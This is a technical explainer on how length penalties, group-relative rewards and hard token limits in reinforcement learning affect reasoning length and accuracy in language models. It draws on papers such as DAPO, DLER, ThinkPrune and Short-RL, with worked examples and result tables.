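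Penalizing length only in correct answers helps long reasoning only slightly in this example, because the long method is right 90% of the time and so still incurs the penalty 90% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.36, compared with 0.5 × (1 − 0.025) = 0.4875 for the guess. The break-even penalty rate rises only from 0.035 to 0.038.

Someone who really values 1,000 tokens at 5% of a correct answer should prefer the guess. But a training set contains thousands of problems with different break-even penalties. If long reasoning raises the success rate from 85% to 90%, the break-even penalty is about 0.004 per 1,000 tokens. If it raises the rate from 10% to 90%, the break-even penalty is about 0.07. A penalty high enough to discourage waste on some problems will therefore remove reasoning that helps a little on others.

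### Comparing a rollout with others

Several methods from 2025 avoid a fixed price by comparing each rollout with others for the same problem. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct answers

R = 1 − α · σ((L − mean) / std)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the correct rollouts for that problem. σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a correct rollout of average length gets a reward of 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter gets about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets about 0.85.

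This makes the penalty per token vary from problem to problem. If correct rollouts average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, a rollout of 5,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.85. On a harder problem with an average of 12,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000, a rollout of 15,000 tokens gets the same reward.

The penalty is also capped, so a correct rollout earns at least 1 − α however long it is. In the example above, the long method earns an average of at least 0.9 × (1 − α) and the guess at most 0.5, so guessing cannot earn more unless α is above 0.44. The highest value the researchers tested was 0.4. This protection is weaker when reasoning improves accuracy less. If the long method is right 90% of the time and the guess 85%, guessing could earn more once α is above about 0.06.

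Arora and Zanette prove that their reward preserves accuracy if every problem has a correct response the model could learn to give, and if the model can learn any set of probabilities over responses. Under these assumptions, the best possible model answers every problem correctly with the shortest correct response, so the dilemma does not arise. In practice, a model often has to choose between methods that are each right only some of the time, as in the example, and the proof does not cover that case.

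They tested the method on two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training for only about 100 steps on 3,200 problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report these changes:

| Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 65% | 1.7 points |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 37% | 2.2 points |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16% | 3.3 points |

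The reductions in length were largest where the original model had written far more than it needed to. Asked for the sum of 1 and 1, it wrote more than a page, while one of the trained models used only a few tokens. The hardest test had the smallest reduction in length and the largest loss of accuracy, but that loss was 3.3 points, or only about ten of the 300 answers (30 problems with ten attempts each).

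The penalty did not cause all of the shortening, since outputs on MATH500 and AIME also became shorter without it (α = 0). The researchers traced this to the training software, which divided the loss by output length. When they removed the division, training without a penalty no longer changed the length. A fair estimate of the penalty's effect would therefore compare each model with the one trained at α = 0, not with the original model.

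Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a different comparison. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, set out its formula, which places each rollout between the shortest and the longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

A correct rollout gets λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout (length L_min) to −0.5 for the longest (length L_max). A wrong rollout gets λ only when λ is negative, and otherwise gets 0, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus but a long one is still penalized. The developers multiply the result by a weight and add it to the reward for correctness.

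With a weight of 1, this reward favours guessing in the running example. The long method's average reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40, because the full penalty applies whether the answer is right or wrong. Guessing averages 0.75, made up of 0.5 for correctness and a bonus of 0.5 half the time. The long method scores higher only if the weight is below about 0.53.

A third approach compares a rollout's length with the length the user asks for. Arora and Zanette note that their penalty cannot target a precise length and point to L1, Aggarwal and Welleck's method for training models to follow a token count given in the prompt. Such training is necessary because, in their tests, models distilled from R1 did not follow instructions to answer within a certain number of tokens.

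The simplest reward for matching a requested length L_target is C − a · |L − L_target|, where a is the penalty for each token of error. This penalizes tokens above the target, but it also means that adding tokens to a shorter output raises the reward. If a problem needs 600 tokens, the request is for 2,000 and a is 0.0002, then 1,400 tokens of filler raise the reward by 0.28. Treating the request as a maximum and penalizing only the excess removes this incentive.

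### When normalization cancels the weight

The weight on a length penalty can be misleading, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Arora and Zanette work through a problem on which every rollout is correct. With their penalty, the rewards then lie between 1 − α and 1. If they are spread evenly over that range, their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest rollout has a reward of about 1, so its advantage is

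(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The α cancels, so the advantage is the same whether the developer sets α to 0.4 or 0.01. GRPO gives exactly the same advantage to a correct rollout when only two in a group of eight are correct, so being the shortest of eight correct answers to an easy problem counts as much as correctly answering a problem that most attempts fail to solve.

When the researchers turned this normalization on, outputs shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their main experiments subtracted the average reward of the other rollouts but did not divide by the standard deviation. α cancels out only when the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong. If some are right and others wrong, the difference in correctness dominates the standard deviation, so a small α still has only a small effect.

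### Charging from the start of training

A penalty that works on a trained reasoning model can ruin one that is still learning to reason. Moonshot applied its length reward only in a later phase, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and said that using it too early harmed training. Yuan and colleagues tested this by applying several length rewards from the first step. They also tested a repaired version of their own called Short-RL. The table gives their results on logic puzzles and on five maths tests, with output lengths from the end of training:

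| Length reward | Logic score | Tokens | Maths score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 2,632 | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 9% | 33 | 0% | 9 |
| Arora and Zanette | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

With the Kimi reward, the maths model ended up writing nine tokens and solving nothing. Two other maths set-ups ended the same way, at eight and nine tokens. Mule and colleagues' model also ended up writing nine tokens, but it kept its accuracy. It was choosing between two options, whereas a model can rarely guess the answer to a competition problem.

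Yuan and colleagues measured a steady fall in the variety of the outputs and blame the collapse on lost exploration. Judging from the formula, the collapse could start early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers. Under a plain reward, the model learns nothing from such a group. Under the Kimi reward, the longer wrong answers get a penalty and the shorter ones don't, so the model learns only to write less. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, reducing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the weight cancels just as α does in a group of correct answers. Once every rollout is wrong and equally short, the rewards are equal again and the model has no incentive to write more.

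Short-RL changes the Kimi reward in three ways:

- It applies the length term only to correct answers, and takes the shortest and longest lengths from those alone.
- It gives the full bonus to any correct answer within a set distance of the shortest one, which was 200 tokens for the logic puzzles.
- It switches the length term off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls too far below the best so far, with a margin of five percentage points for the puzzles.

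The first two changes preserved the variety of outputs, but accuracy was still unstable in some runs, possibly because guessing can still earn more reward than the long method. In the running example, with a weight of 1 and the length term applied only to correct answers, the long method earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the guess earns 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If guessing spreads and accuracy drops, the switch removes the length term, so only correctness counts until accuracy recovers.

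The comparison does not rank the methods fairly, because Moonshot did not design its reward for the start of training, and Arora and Zanette applied theirs briefly to models that could already reason. The table also has no error margins, and Short-RL's 14-point gain on the puzzles with a fifth of the tokens is surprisingly large. The more cautious and more useful finding is that its maths scores were close to those of ordinary training in all three set-ups. The models were all small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest ones.

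### Where difficulty-adaptive penalties fail

A length penalty adapts to difficulty if the penalty per token depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Arora and Zanette do this by comparing an answer's length with that of other correct answers. At α = 0.2, their 7-billion-parameter model used 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 27% fewer on AIME. The cosine reward adapts even more strongly, since it can reward length on problems the model usually fails and penalize it on problems the model nearly always solves. Short-RL responds to difficulty only through the accuracy of the whole batch.

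Each of these signals is an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a problem needs. Comparisons within a group are unreliable when few rollouts are correct. If only two are correct, each is one standard deviation from their mean, however much their lengths differ. Arora and Zanette's formula therefore gives the same two rewards for lengths of 3,000 and 3,010 tokens as for 3,000 and 12,000. The Kimi formula has a similar problem, since the shortest rollout gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5 even if they are ten tokens apart. Short-RL's 200-token margin prevents training from rewarding such small differences.

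The group average also falls during training as the model learns to write shorter correct answers. Answers that used to be short become average, and the next update again favours the shortest. A fixed penalty per token stops shortening outputs once further shortening would reduce accuracy too much, but a penalty based on comparison with the group is the same for being one standard deviation too long at 400 tokens as at 4,000. This could explain why accuracy fell so much more with Arora and Zanette's reward in the longer runs by Yuan and colleagues, though the earlier start could also explain it.

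Batch accuracy can hide worse performance on hard problems. Suppose a tenth of the problems in each batch are hard, and the model's success rate on them falls from 40% to zero while everything else stays the same. Batch accuracy drops by four percentage points, which is within Short-RL's five-point margin, so the length term stays on. A separate threshold for each problem would detect the drop, but each problem's accuracy would be estimated from only a few rollouts.

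Applying the length penalty only to correct answers avoids discouraging long attempts at problems the model cannot yet solve, but it also does nothing to discourage needlessly long wrong answers. Under GRPO's original loss formula, which penalizes each token of a wrong answer less the longer the answer is, those wrong answers can keep growing while correct answers shrink. The average length may then hardly change, even though the penalty is working as designed on correct answers.

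Success rates also can't distinguish an easy problem from one whose answer is easy to guess. A model that doesn't understand a yes-or-no question will still answer it correctly half the time. The shortest correct answers are likely to be guesses, and a length penalty that compares correct answers with one another will give those guesses the highest reward.

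## What does a hard length limit teach a model?

A length limit acts as a length penalty even when the reward has no length term. A rollout that reaches the limit is usually cut off before it gives an answer, so it is scored as a failure. Length below the limit doesn't affect the reward.

### Why training needs a limit

Without a limit, a rollout stuck in a loop would never end. Long rollouts also take up memory, because the software keeps intermediate results for every token until the rollout finishes. They also delay the update, which in a simple set-up cannot start until every rollout is complete. *DAPO* notes that the few longest rollouts usually account for most of the generation time. If 8,191 rollouts end within 5,000 tokens and one runs to 20,000, most of the processors sit idle for roughly three quarters of the time.

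Training with a high length limit can require more computing time than a small team can afford. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built the small maths model DeepScaleR in 2025, estimated that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens would take 70,000 A100 GPU hours, even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Developers who limit output length to save money also change what the model learns. *PAEC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, set its limit below the common 8,192 tokens. The limit cut off about a tenth of outputs at first, but that share soon fell and stayed low. *PAEC* acknowledges that the limit may have selected against long outputs.

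### Answering before the cut-off

Suppose a model can solve a problem 80% of the time by reasoning for 12,000 tokens. If it stops and answers at 7,900 tokens, it is right only 30% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the average rewards are:

| Length limit | Reason for 12,000 tokens | Answer at 7,900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0.30 |
| 16,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.30 |

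Under the 8,000-token limit, training favours the early answer, even though the model would be right far more often with more tokens. It would do so even if the early answer were right only 1% of the time because, unlike with a fixed penalty per token, the accuracy gained by reasoning past the limit doesn't add to the reward.

Training can also teach the model to shorten its reasoning, which is better than guessing early. If a few rollouts happen to skip detours and finish in 7,000 tokens, and are right 60% of the time, training will reinforce them over the early guess. But it can only reinforce condensed solutions that the model already writes sometimes.

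Outputs also tend to be well below the limit, because a model's output length varies between rollouts. If lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, 46% of rollouts exceed an 8,000-token limit when the average is 7,900. About 2% exceed it when the average is 6,000.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter maths model whose training began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off roughly 40% of its rollouts. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because more rollouts finished in time. Accuracy among the finished rollouts fell sharply. Early guessing could explain this drop, but so could a change in which rollouts finished. The rollouts that had been cut off were probably attempts at harder problems, so they would lower the average once they started to finish, even if the model's reasoning hadn't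 got worse.

### How to score a truncated rollout

Developers can score a truncated rollout as wrong, score it below a wrong answer, or leave it out of the update. Take a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, three wrong answers and three truncated attempts. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong (0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
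| Scored below wrong (−1) | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| Left out (advantage set to 0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

Scoring responses cut off at the length limit as wrong teaches the model to finish, but it also discourages sound but unfinished reasoning. *DAPO* calls this reward noise.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, chose the harsher score of −1 for truncated outputs. About 10% of their model's outputs had repeated themselves excessively and become abnormally long. With this score, any answer is better than none. In the table, the truncated rollouts pull the group's average below zero, so even wrong answers get a positive advantage and become more likely. Tan and colleagues noticed this and capped the advantage of a wrong answer at zero, though a wrong answer still fares better than a truncated one.

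Over-long filtering leaves truncated rollouts out of training, so the model isn't penalized for unfinished reasoning, even when that reasoning is stuck in a loop or at a dead end. An attempt that would otherwise end in a wrong answer avoids its −0.58 penalty by continuing to the limit, so filtering can encourage the model to make failed attempts longer.

Filtering doesn't necessarily preserve the 12,000-token method either. Suppose half the rollouts reason past the limit and the other half answer early. If the truncated rollouts still count as zeros in the group's average, that average is 0.15, and the early answers score above it, at 0.30. Training then reinforces the early answers and skips the long attempts. To remove this pressure, the software has to leave truncated rollouts out of the average as well.

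Filtering made outputs longer in two studies, but its effect on performance was mixed. *VL Norm* (2025) tested DAPO's methods on a 3-billion-parameter model solving Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest outputs and DAPO's graded punishment the shortest, and neither method was effective. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, the more truncated rollouts the researchers filtered, the faster length grew towards the limit. When they filtered all of them, performance improved quickly and then declined. A selective filter did better in the end, in part because repetitive outputs were still penalized.

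Whether it is better to filter out truncated rollouts or penalize them may depend on what kind of rollout hits the limit. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that a 20,000-token limit mostly catches unproductive outputs, and that filtering helps more on tasks that need short or medium-length reasoning. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes an Nvidia model, reports that filtering steadied training and improved results until the last stage, when the limit was 32,000 tokens and penalizing over-long rollouts worked better. Both results make sense if a tight limit cuts off a lot of good reasoning and a generous one mostly cuts off loops. The Skywork team's results fit this explanation less well. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the team found that penalizing truncated rollouts saved tokens and preserved the model's ability to improve later, while one form of filtering increased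 the share of truncated rollouts.

### DAPO's graded punishment

*DAPO* replaces the sudden drop at the limit with a slope. Its limit is 20,480 tokens, and a punishment begins 4,096 tokens earlier, at 16,384. For an output of L tokens, the software adds this term to the reward:

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is above 20,480

Correct answers otherwise earn +1 and wrong ones −1, so the totals are:

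| Output length | Correct | Wrong or no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 17,408 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| 20,480 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Over the limit | n/a | −2.00 |

While the penalty is rising gradually, extra reasoning can still increase the expected reward. Continuing from 16,384 to 18,432 tokens lowers the reward by 0.5, and each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02, so the extra 2,048 tokens have to raise the success rate by 25 points to make up for the penalty. The gradual penalty also lets the model learn about the limit before reaching it, instead of only from failures. Beyond 20,480 tokens, the problem of the early answer returns.

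The ByteDance team added its techniques one at a time and measured the AIME 2024 score after each. Filtering came first and raised the score from 30% to 36%. Allowing larger increases in token probabilities raised it to 38%, the graded punishment to 41%, a change to the loss formula to 42%, and dynamic sampling, a method for choosing training problems, to 50%. The graded punishment's three-point gain is equivalent to about one more problem solved. The gains might also have been different if the techniques had been added in another order, since each could fix only the faults that remained.

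### Raising the limit, or tightening it

A developer can also change the limit during training. Luo and colleagues raised DeepScaleR's limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens after 1,040 steps, and to 24,000 after 1,520. The first stage used eight graphics processors, and the later stages used 32. According to Agentica's project page, *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.9% to 33% in the first stage and reached 43% by the end of training. The page gives contradictory figures for the middle stage, but Agentica's page for a later coding model, *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, puts accuracy at the end of that stage at 38%.

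The whole run took 3,800 processor hours, about an eighteenth of the estimate for repeating R1's training. Staging doesn't account for the whole difference, because the estimate assumed about 8,000 steps and DeepScaleR needed fewer than 2,000. DeepScaleR also started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, went in the opposite direction. They took models that could already reason and trained them with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. Truncated rollouts scored zero, and the prompt stated the limit. After each stage they kept the version with the shortest outputs, provided its accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth. The table gives averages over four maths tests:

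| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Much of the original length was evidently unnecessary. After training, hesitation phrases became much rarer, and calculation took up a slightly larger share of the text. On one simple question, the trained model used 166 tokens to restate and understand the problem, down from 453 in the original model.

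Only the first model kept its accuracy. Hou and colleagues call it unsaturated because it had been trained by imitation but not by reinforcement learning. Further training could therefore improve its reasoning while the limit shortened it. The other two models had already had reinforcement learning, so they had less to gain, and each lost about three points of accuracy.

For the small models, tightening the limit in stages worked better than starting at 2,000 tokens. The distilled model averaged 3,574 tokens after staged training and 4,650 after direct training, with similar accuracy. The staged model also had more rounds of training, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. Stages did not help preserve QwQ-32B's accuracy, which dropped steeply on AIME once its reasoning became shorter than a certain length.

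### DLER's case for plain truncation

Losses like these have led researchers to design more elaborate length penalties. *DLER: Doing Length Penalty Right* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, argues that the rest of the training causes the losses. Its only penalty is a reward of zero for rollouts over 4,000 tokens. The team used it to train R1-distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on DeepScaleR's 40,000 maths problems, and identified three causes of lost accuracy.

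The first is biased advantage estimates. Under a tight limit, whether a rollout finishes in time is partly luck, and GRPO can greatly magnify that luck. In a group of 16 rollouts, a correct answer given in time gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one, but +1 if there are eight. Like GRPO, DLER subtracts the group's average, but it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 problems rather than of the group, and a single lucky rollout hardly affects that. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME kept falling under GRPO, but with the new divisor it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly three points higher at a similar length.

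The paper also includes a proof that more variable rewards lead to more bias. The proof is less convincing than the experiment because it assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, when they are actually 0 or 1, and counts any rescaling of the advantage as bias.

Another cause is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When it collapses, rollouts become nearly identical, and training is less likely to find a shorter route to the answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that clipping excluded about 1% of tokens from the update, many of them words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. Such tokens usually start with a low probability, and with the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops it. DLER uses DAPO's fix, which raises the upper limit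 to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%. Entropy then recovered after an initial drop.

The remaining cause is sparse reward. Early in training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because all 16 ran over the limit. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of the problems. When the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing directly from either kind of problem. DLER uses DAPO's dynamic sampling, which discards these problems and draws others until the batch is full. Harder problems enter the batch once the model starts to solve some of them within 4,000 tokens.

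Without dynamic sampling, outputs levelled off at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With dynamic sampling, they shrank quickly, then grew again to use more of the allowed length. The researchers attribute the plateau to overfitting to easy problems. The effect is probably indirect, since easy problems take up space in the batch that more useful ones could fill.

With all three remedies in place, outputs became much shorter and accuracy did not fall. The token counts are averages over five maths tests:

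| Model | Tokens | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, original | 10,499 | 84.3% | 29.8% |
| 1.5 billion, DLER | 2,466 | 87.0% | 34.4% |
| 7 billion, original | 7,747 | 93.6% | 55.4% |
| 7 billion, DLER | 2,405 | 94.2% | 55.6% |

The reductions are 77% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger, so the paper's headline figure of over 70% is true of the first and very nearly true of the second. When the researchers replaced truncation with more complicated penalties, including a cosine-shaped one, they could trade some accuracy for brevity or the reverse, but could not improve both. Truncation also took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the limit.

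The comparison with the original models favors DLER, though, because both originals had learned by imitation alone and reinforcement learning could be expected to improve them. DeepScaleR trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems, but with limits of up to 24,000 tokens, and it scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.4% for DLER. The two runs differed in other ways too, but DLER might have scored several points higher with a longer limit.

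A test on a stronger model gave a similar result. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Its outputs shrank by more than half, and its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the loss to public training problems that are too easy for such a model. To recover the lost accuracy, they kept only the largest quarter of the changes that training had made to the model's parameters, scaled these down to 70%, and added them to the original parameters. The AIME score rose to 66.7%, with outputs still 46% shorter than the original model's.

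They also tried a limit that varies with difficulty, with 2,000 tokens for problems the model usually solves and 4,000 for the rest. This shortened outputs by a further 15% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. The larger model lost 1.7 points on AIME, about half a problem.

A model that writes shorter outputs can make more attempts in the same time. The 7-billion-parameter DLER model took 85 seconds to write 256 attempts at an AIME problem, and at least one attempt was correct on 83.3% of the problems. The original model needed only 16 attempts to reach the same figure, but they took 221 seconds. With four attempts each, the original solved 77.8% of the problems and DLER solved 66.7%, so some of the original's longer reasoning was finding solutions that DLER missed. These percentages count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which is useful in practice only if someone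 can pick out the correct attempt.

### Does the model use more room when it gets it?

A model trained under a 4,000-token limit never generates a 4,001st token during that training, so no update directly teaches it what to do there. Its behaviour beyond the limit depends on what it learned before this training and how far the new habits generalise to longer outputs.

Hou and colleagues trained a small distilled model with a 4,000-token limit, then tested it with a limit of 32,768. It averaged 8,301 tokens on AIME, down from 15,484 before training. They take this as a sign that the model can still reason at length when a problem is hard. But an average can't show whether the tokens beyond 4,000 were useful, and a few runaway outputs could raise it considerably.

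DLER's version of the same model was also trained with a 4,000-token limit and had about 32,000 tokens available in the test, but it averaged only 3,551 on AIME. The two projects scored truncated rollouts the same way, so the scoring rule can't explain the difference. Possible explanations are that DLER trained on far more problems, that it took steps to preserve variety, and that Hou and colleagues chose which version to keep partly by its accuracy.

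Filtering may make it easier for a model to benefit from more room. Agentica left truncated rollouts out of the update when it trained DeepCoder-14B, a coding model, with limits of 16,000 and then 32,000 tokens. It gives these scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, under different limits:

| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | 45.6% | 57.9% | 60.6% |
| The R1-distilled model it started from | 50.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |

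Agentica credits filtering for the gain at 64,000 tokens, twice the training limit. It reports no results for a version trained without filtering, so the longer training limit might explain some of the gain. With a 16,000-token limit, the trained model did worse than the original because that limit often cut off its longer outputs. A buyer who set that limit to control costs would have got better results from the original model.

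## What is lost when reasoning is trained to be shorter?

DLER's shortened models kept their accuracy, while two of ThinkPrune's lost some. Before-and-after comparisons like these show accuracy at only two reasoning lengths. To test more lengths, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained a series of models with the same recipe but length penalties of different strengths.

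### Accuracy peaks at a middle length

The experiments started from three small models: an R1-distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion. On the distilled model, they compared the GRPO and DAPO losses without a length penalty, Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP, and DRPO. ALP penalises each token more on problems the model usually solves, while DRPO gives shorter correct answers more weight in the update. The Qwen models were trained only with the DAPO loss, with and without ALP. The tests covered competition maths and, for the distilled model, programming.

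In most cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged over 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 19.5% without a penalty, but averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7% with the best ALP setting. The distilled model's accuracy peaked in a similar way on every maths test, whichever penalty was used.

One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly beat the best penalized one. Another was AIME 2025, the hardest of the maths tests, where the larger Qwen model rose from 13.3% to 21.5%. Both Qwen models kept improving on it up to the longest outputs, so the best length depends on the problems.

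Nohara and colleagues checked two other explanations on the distilled model. Heavily penalized models still did worse when every run had the same computing time, so the fewer tokens they process in training don't fully explain their results. The pattern also held when the researchers doubled the test's 32,000-token output limit to check whether long outputs failed because they were cut off. The share of truncated outputs hardly changed, so most of the outputs cut off at 32,000 tokens would have run past 64,000 too. Runaway outputs could still explain part of the decline, since they fail under both limits.

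The curve compares separately trained models. It doesn't show that adding tokens to a particular answer would first help and then hurt.

### Why the most common answer keeps improving

The researchers gave each model the same problem 16 or 64 times, depending on the test, and grouped the attempts by their final answer. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of attempts that give any other answer. Mode accuracy kept rising with length in cases where single-attempt accuracy had levelled off or fallen.

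An invented example with four problems shows how this can happen:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts on each of problems 1–3 | 90% | 70% |
| Correct attempts on problem 4 | 30% | 45% |
| Most common answer to problem 4 | wrong (60%) | correct (45%) |
| Accuracy of single attempts | 75% | 64% |
| Mode accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 17.5% | 36% |

Longer reasoning corrects a mistake that the model usually made on problem 4. It also makes single attempts less reliable on the other three problems, although the correct answer is still the most common one. This loss outweighs the gain on problem 4, so average accuracy for single attempts falls.

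Nohara and colleagues measured this scatter but did not establish its cause. A longer attempt has more steps that can go wrong and more chances to abandon a correct answer, and either could explain the scatter.

Someone who runs a model once should want the reasoning length at which single attempts do best. Longer reasoning may help someone who runs it many times and takes the most common answer, but the extra tokens add up. Sixteen attempts of 12,000 tokens use 192,000 tokens, enough for 29 attempts of 6,600. A fair comparison would give the longer-reasoning and shorter-reasoning models the same total number of tokens.

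### Testing at several token budgets

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their models with budgets from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of their experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. In the basic training setup, a rollout could run to 16,000 tokens, but only a correct answer within 4,000 tokens earned a reward.

In the first phase of training, average length fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. In the second, it stayed roughly level while accuracy recovered. A developer who stopped after the first phase would therefore see a loss of accuracy that further training might repair.

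The budget also changed which reward looked best. The Kimi k1.5 reward did well at 2,000 tokens, but at 32,000 its accuracy stagnated or collapsed. Laser, a reward that gives a bonus for correct answers below a target length, lost accuracy at first at 32,000 tokens and then recovered. With a 2,000-token budget, a model can improve its score just by finishing within the limit. If the shortened model also matches the original at 32,000 tokens, the missing text was probably padding, but if it beats the original at 2,000 and falls short of it at 32,000, it has lost some ability.

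Wu and colleagues also tracked the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. Wrong answers were typically longer, so average length can fall because the model gives up sooner on hopeless attempts or because it shortens sound solutions. To see which outputs mattered, the researchers left different groups out of the update:

- When they left out all wrong answers, the model learned only that short correct answers beat long correct ones. After about 400 steps, its outputs collapsed and it stopped reasoning.
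- When they left out everything over 4,000 tokens, the model began after about 200 steps to write overlong outputs that were almost all wrong. Over-long filtering creates the same loophole.
- When they left out only the correct answers over 4,000 tokens, outputs became somewhat longer and accuracy improved.

The last result is good evidence of lost capability, because the basic reward had discouraged long solutions that worked. The choice of training problems mattered too. Outputs collapsed when the researchers trained only on problems that the model solved in at most half its attempts. Training on easier problems was stable and gave about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on the full set.

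The researchers then applied their recipe, with easier problems and 24 rollouts for each, to six Qwen3 models. On AIME 2025, average accuracy held or rose for all six, but three of them solved fewer problems at least once in eight attempts:

| Model | Tokens | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20,900 → 16,000 | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% |
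| Qwen3-8B | 17,900 → 12,800 | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,900 → 5,100 | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% |

These losses are one, one and two problems out of 30, and any of them could be due to chance. But DLER's 7-billion-parameter model also solved fewer problems than the original model when each had four attempts. Both results would make sense if training for brevity made a model more consistent on problems it can already solve but removed some of the detours that occasionally help it solve a harder one. Average accuracy alone would not show both effects.

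### Shorter outputs can still contain padding

A length penalty applies equally to useful text and padding. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to separate the two by interrupting a model after each reasoning step and making it answer. They counted everything after the first correct answer as padding, and trained a small classifier to recognize padding from a model's internal activity.

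On LiveCodeBench, a length penalty shortened the reasoning by 8%, but the share of outputs that the classifier flagged as padded rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. The error margins overlap, and in pairwise comparisons by a language model, penalized and unpenalized outputs came out about equally padded. The penalty probably didn't increase padding, but there is no sign that it reduced padding either.

Parekh and Goyal then withheld the reward from rollouts that the classifier flagged. The flagged share fell to 7.6%, while length fell by only 4%. The final model solved about 24 of the 131 test problems, compared with 28 for ordinary training. The difference is small, but it suggests a problem with the definition of padding. Checking a correct answer looks like padding to researchers who already have the answer, but the model has to reason without it, and the same checking may catch a mistake on the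 next problem.

A short output can also contain steps that never lead to the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a model's predictions rely on such steps and found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between this reliance and whether the answer was correct. An evaluation that measures only accuracy and length can therefore miss wasted reasoning.

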